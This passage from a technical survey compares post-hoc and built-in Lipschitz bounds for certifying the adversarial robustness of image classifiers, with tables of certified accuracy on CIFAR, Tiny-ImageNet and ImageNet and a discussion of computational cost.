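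In this experiment, each network learns an invertible matrix $U$ and measures the length of a vector $x$ as $\|U^{-1}x\|$. The guaranteed Euclidean bound is therefore the condition number of $U$, which Kuang and colleagues did not limit. Principal component analysis has a Euclidean constant of exactly 1, so it is more tightly constrained than the networks. The other neural networks could also learn $U$, but they did not benefit much from it.

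Kuang and colleagues also searched for the largest slope of each autoencoder in its learned norm. The quadrature networks' bounds were 1.3 to 1.9 times the largest slope found, compared with 1.9 to 4 times for the ReLU networks trained the same way. The search used only three starting pairs, so the true ratios may be smaller. Networks with the FullSort activation came closer to their bounds at every code size, but their reconstruction errors were 13 to 95% higher than those of the quadrature networks.

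## Built-in bounds and after-the-fact bounds compared

GloRo training and 1-Lipschitz layers both use the Lipschitz bound during training, while the weights can still change. Post-hoc methods such as LipSDP run after training and can only prove a tighter bound for the weights they are given. To compare the two approaches, we need to know how much of the bound's looseness a better calculation can remove and how much requires different weights.

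### How far a better calculation can go

Here is an invented example. A standard classifier has a margin of 5 on some image, a product bound of 1,000,000 and a true Lipschitz constant of 50. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.5 on the same image. The radius formula $M/(\sqrt2\,L)$ gives:

| Network | Margin | Constant in the formula | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, product bound | 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.0000035 |
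| Standard, exact constant | 5 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 1-Lipschitz | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |

Using the exact Lipschitz constant makes the radius 20,000 times larger without changing any weights, and no valid global bound can give a larger radius in this formula. To reach a radius of 0.35 with a constant of 50, the network would need a margin of 25, which only training can produce. The 1-Lipschitz network does better because training gave it five times as much margin relative to its Lipschitz constant.

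A local bound could certify more than 0.07 if the standard network is flatter near this image, but never more than the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, measured how much tightening reduces Lipschitz bounds on real networks. They used a tool called GeoLIP to compute semidefinite bounds for fully connected MNIST classifiers, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel. The constants below are for a single class score.

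| Network | Product bound | Semidefinite bound | Largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units | 579 | 185 | 175 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden units | 2,697 | 425 | 307 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 82 million | 8,327 | 1,131 |

For the smallest network, a search through every activation pattern also gave 175, so this is the exact constant and the semidefinite bound is 6% too large. In the eight-layer network, the semidefinite program reduces the bound by a factor of about 9,900, to at most 7.4 times the true constant. This is strong evidence that post-hoc analysis can remove most of the looseness in a small network. But even if the true constant of every score were as low as 1,131, a margin of 10 would give a radius of only $10/(2\times1{,}131) \approx 0.0044$, or about one brightness level out of 255.

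Wang and colleagues also prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, LipSDP's Euclidean bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times the best slope-based bound. Guaranteeing a smaller factor for the underlying matrix problem is NP-hard. A better analysis of such networks would therefore have to use information beyond the slopes, such as the biases.

### The case for each approach

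Of the two approaches, only post-hoc analysis works on an existing network without retraining. The designer can also choose any architecture the method can handle. Post-hoc analysis doesn't lower clean accuracy, whereas GloRo training did on CIFAR-10.

With a built-in bound, training can increase the margins that the certificate later uses. Brau and colleagues point out that a tighter estimate for an ordinary network doesn't do this, because the network wasn't trained to push its decision boundary away from the data. The constraint also need not exclude useful functions. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. It is unknown whether this result extends to functions with several outputs, such as most classifiers.

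For plain feedforward networks, Sandwich layers can represent every function that LipSDP certifies at a given bound, so checking the bound after training allows no functions that building it in would exclude. The difference is that ordinary training does not optimize for large margins at that bound.

Wang and Manchester trained Lipschitz-bounded networks and an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10, then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. At a perturbation size of 0.28, the bounded networks were up to almost 60 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. A successful attack finds an adversarial example within that distance, so no after-the-fact method could have certified the image. With a suitable bound, every layer type except AOL also had higher clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images) than the ordinary network, but too small a bound lowered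 clean accuracy.

### Certified accuracy on small images

The next table gives certified robust accuracy at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Most figures come from the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues. BRONet is the block-reflector network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). The extra data is a set of synthetic images generated by a diffusion model.

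An asterisk marks networks with their own architecture and training recipe, which aren't directly comparable with the rest. A dash means no figure is given.

| Data | Network | Year | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, product bound* | 2021 | – | No | 85.7% | 0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo* | 2021 | – | No | 77.0% | 58.4% | – | – |
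| CIFAR-10 | Trained with local bounds* | 2021 | – | No | – | 60.7% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL* | 2023 | 236M | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
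| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL* | 2023 | 236M | No | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sandwich* | 2023 | 26M | No | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | No | 53.0% | 40.2% | 28.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | No | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
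| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | Yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo* | 2021 | – | No | – | 22.4% | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL* | 2023 | 1.1B | No | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Sandwich* | 2023 | 39M | No | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |
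| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 2024 | 83M | No | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 2025 | 75M | No | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The 0% for the standard network reflects the looseness of its product bound, but a tighter bound would probably not help much. The largest slope Leino and colleagues found for a score difference in that network was 1,100. Even if this were the exact constant, certifying an image at radius 0.14 would require a margin of 155.

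LipSDP is not in the table because these networks are far too large for it. LipLT scales to larger networks, but *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses it as a regularizer during training, so the accuracy of the resulting networks wouldn't show the effect of tightening the bound after training.

LipNeXt uses LiResNet's overall structure, loss and training recipe, so these two are the easiest to compare. BRONet uses a different loss. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the smaller LipNeXt and BRONet are almost equal in size and clean accuracy, but LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at radius 0.14 and 3.4 points higher at 0.42.

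Without extra data, AOL and SLL both have higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at radius 0.42 on CIFAR-10, according to Hu and colleagues' table, although they describe AOL's 49.0% as the only better result. The larger LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy than the smaller one at this radius, which fits their observation that, without extra data, bigger networks gain clean accuracy but lose certified accuracy.

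### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for radius 0.14 and radius 1, so each radius has its own clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean (model for 0.14) | Certified at 0.14 | Clean (model for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 51M | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++, 2024 | 83M | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
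| BRONet, 2025 | 86M | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86M | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1B | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2B | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The LipNeXt paper reports an improvement over earlier work of 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 0.14. The 3-point figure excludes the BRONet trained with extra data, which comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt with about a twentieth of the parameters. At radius 1, the only other network in the comparison is about a fortieth as large as the largest LipNeXt.

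In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt helped more than deepening it. With 32 layers, going from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. With 2,048 channels, going from 32 to 64 layers added only 0.7 percentage points, and 128 layers were no better than 64.

### Layers, losses and data

The choice of layer seems to matter less than the training data. Hu and colleagues reproduce results from the BRONet paper for seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, all with extra data and 59 to 83 million parameters. Five use orthogonal layers, one uses SLL and one uses Lipschitz regularization. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.14 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. Regularization reached 78.1% and BRO, an orthogonal layer, reached 78.3%, so a training penalty can give about as useful a bound as exactly orthogonal layers.

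Extra data raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at radius 0.14 and by 12 points at 0.42, with the same number of parameters. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 result in which doubling the training set added about 5% certified robust accuracy.

The loss function can also change the ranking. Brau and colleagues describe a loss, introduced for AOL, with a temperature setting. Raising the temperature increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. AOL's CIFAR-10 results fit this description, with 71.6% clean accuracy but the best certified accuracy at radius 0.42 without extra data. AOL might lose some of its advantage at that radius with a different loss.

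In 2024, Prach, Brau and others systematically compared the memory use, speed and certified robust accuracy of 1-Lipschitz layers. Brau and colleagues recommend this comparison for choosing a layer but decline to name a single best one, because the choice depends on the available memory and compute, the architecture and the target radius. They also credit the comparison with showing that skip connections improve performance.

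### What certification costs

A global post-hoc bound requires one calculation for the whole network, after which certifying an image takes a single forward pass, as with a built-in bound. Only local methods repeat their calculation for every image. The following times come from different computers, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Time before certification | Time per image | Largest network in these tests |
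|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 17.8 minutes per training pass through ImageNet | One forward pass | 2 billion parameters |
| LiResNet | 5.3 minutes per training pass, with 51M parameters | One forward pass | 83 million parameters |
| LipSDP-Neuron, one program | 12 minutes after training | One forward pass | 3,000 hidden units |
| GeoLIP | 5.5 minutes per class after training | One forward pass | 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer |
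| Local bounds of Shi and colleagues | None | 137 seconds | 6-layer convolutional network for Tiny-ImageNet |

Built-in methods therefore handle far larger networks, but they add computation throughout training. In Wang and Manchester's tests on CIFAR-100, networks with 48 million parameters took 55 seconds per training pass with orthogonal layers, 73 with AOL and 78 with Sandwich layers. An SLL network with 118 million parameters took 121 seconds per pass and was less accurate under attack than a Sandwich network with 12 million parameters, which took 23 seconds.

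The number format also affects how much compute these networks need. LiResNet's power iteration sometimes overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic on ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, so it can't take full advantage of low precision either.

Randomized smoothing can also certify an existing network. It adds random noise to an image many times and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. A suitable transformation of the smoothed class probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the certificate doesn't depend on layer-by-layer bounds. But we can only estimate those probabilities by sampling. According to Hu and colleagues, this takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and existing methods typically allow up to a 0.1%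 chance of a false certificate.

Built-in certificates can also fail if the software is wrong, even when the theorem behind them is correct. Tobler and others found exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference implementation, though this doesn't prove that GloRo's reported accuracies are wrong. To avoid underestimating a norm, as power iteration can, Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

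### The missing experiments

All of these comparisons change more than when the bound is imposed. Meunier and colleagues could not put their CPL layers into the same architectures as SOC and Cayley layers because the designs were too different. They retrained SOC with their own settings, but they used the best published Cayley model and took the results for an improved SOC method from its paper.

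A fairer test could start with fully connected networks small enough for LipSDP. We could train one normally, one with a penalty on the product bound and one with Sandwich layers, all with the same widths and data. We would then bound all three with LipSDP and compare their certified robust accuracy at the same radii. Since Sandwich layers can represent every network that LipSDP can certify, any advantage would have to come from training.

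We can't yet separate the effects of architecture, size and data on ImageNet. To do so, we also need to train LipNeXt with extra data and train a BRONet or LiResNet with a billion parameters.

### What the product bound leaves out

In all the cases above, the bound is loose because the product assumes that every layer's worst case happens at once. The cases differ in what information is missing and how we can recover it.

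| Case | Missing information | Recovery by analysis | Recovery by architecture | Recovery by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned layers | Directions that each layer stretches | SeqLip, LipSDP, ECLipsE | Orthogonal layers | Penalty on the product |
| Badly scaled ReLU units | Scales that can move between layers | Rescaling, LipSDP | Orthogonal layers | Penalty on the product |
| Opposing ReLU units | Slopes are never negative | LipSDP | Sandwich layers | Penalty, if the network finds a better form |
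| Units never active together | Biases and reachable inputs | Exact and local methods | MaxMin and similar activations | Penalty can shrink dead units' weights |
| Residual blocks | Whether the branch opposes the input | Slope inequalities for the block | CPL, SLL, linear branches | Penalty on the blocks' norms |
| Batch normalization | Which multiplier applies to which feature | Merging with the linear layer | Leaving it out | Merged bound in the loss |
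| Layer normalization | The smallest variance that can occur | Local limits on the variance | Centering without division | – |
| Attention | The size of the tokens | Bounds for limited tokens | Distance-based or cosine attention | Caps on weight norms |

Layer normalization and attention differ from the other cases because a single layer can be extremely steep or have no finite Lipschitz constant. Aligning the layers doesn't solve this. We have to either restrict the layer's inputs or replace the layer.

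Researchers have tested orthogonal layers and penalties on ImageNet classifiers, while LipSDP and exact methods remain limited to small networks. Biases are especially hard to use in bounds computed after training. This matters less with MaxMin, because the biases never determine whether a unit is dead.
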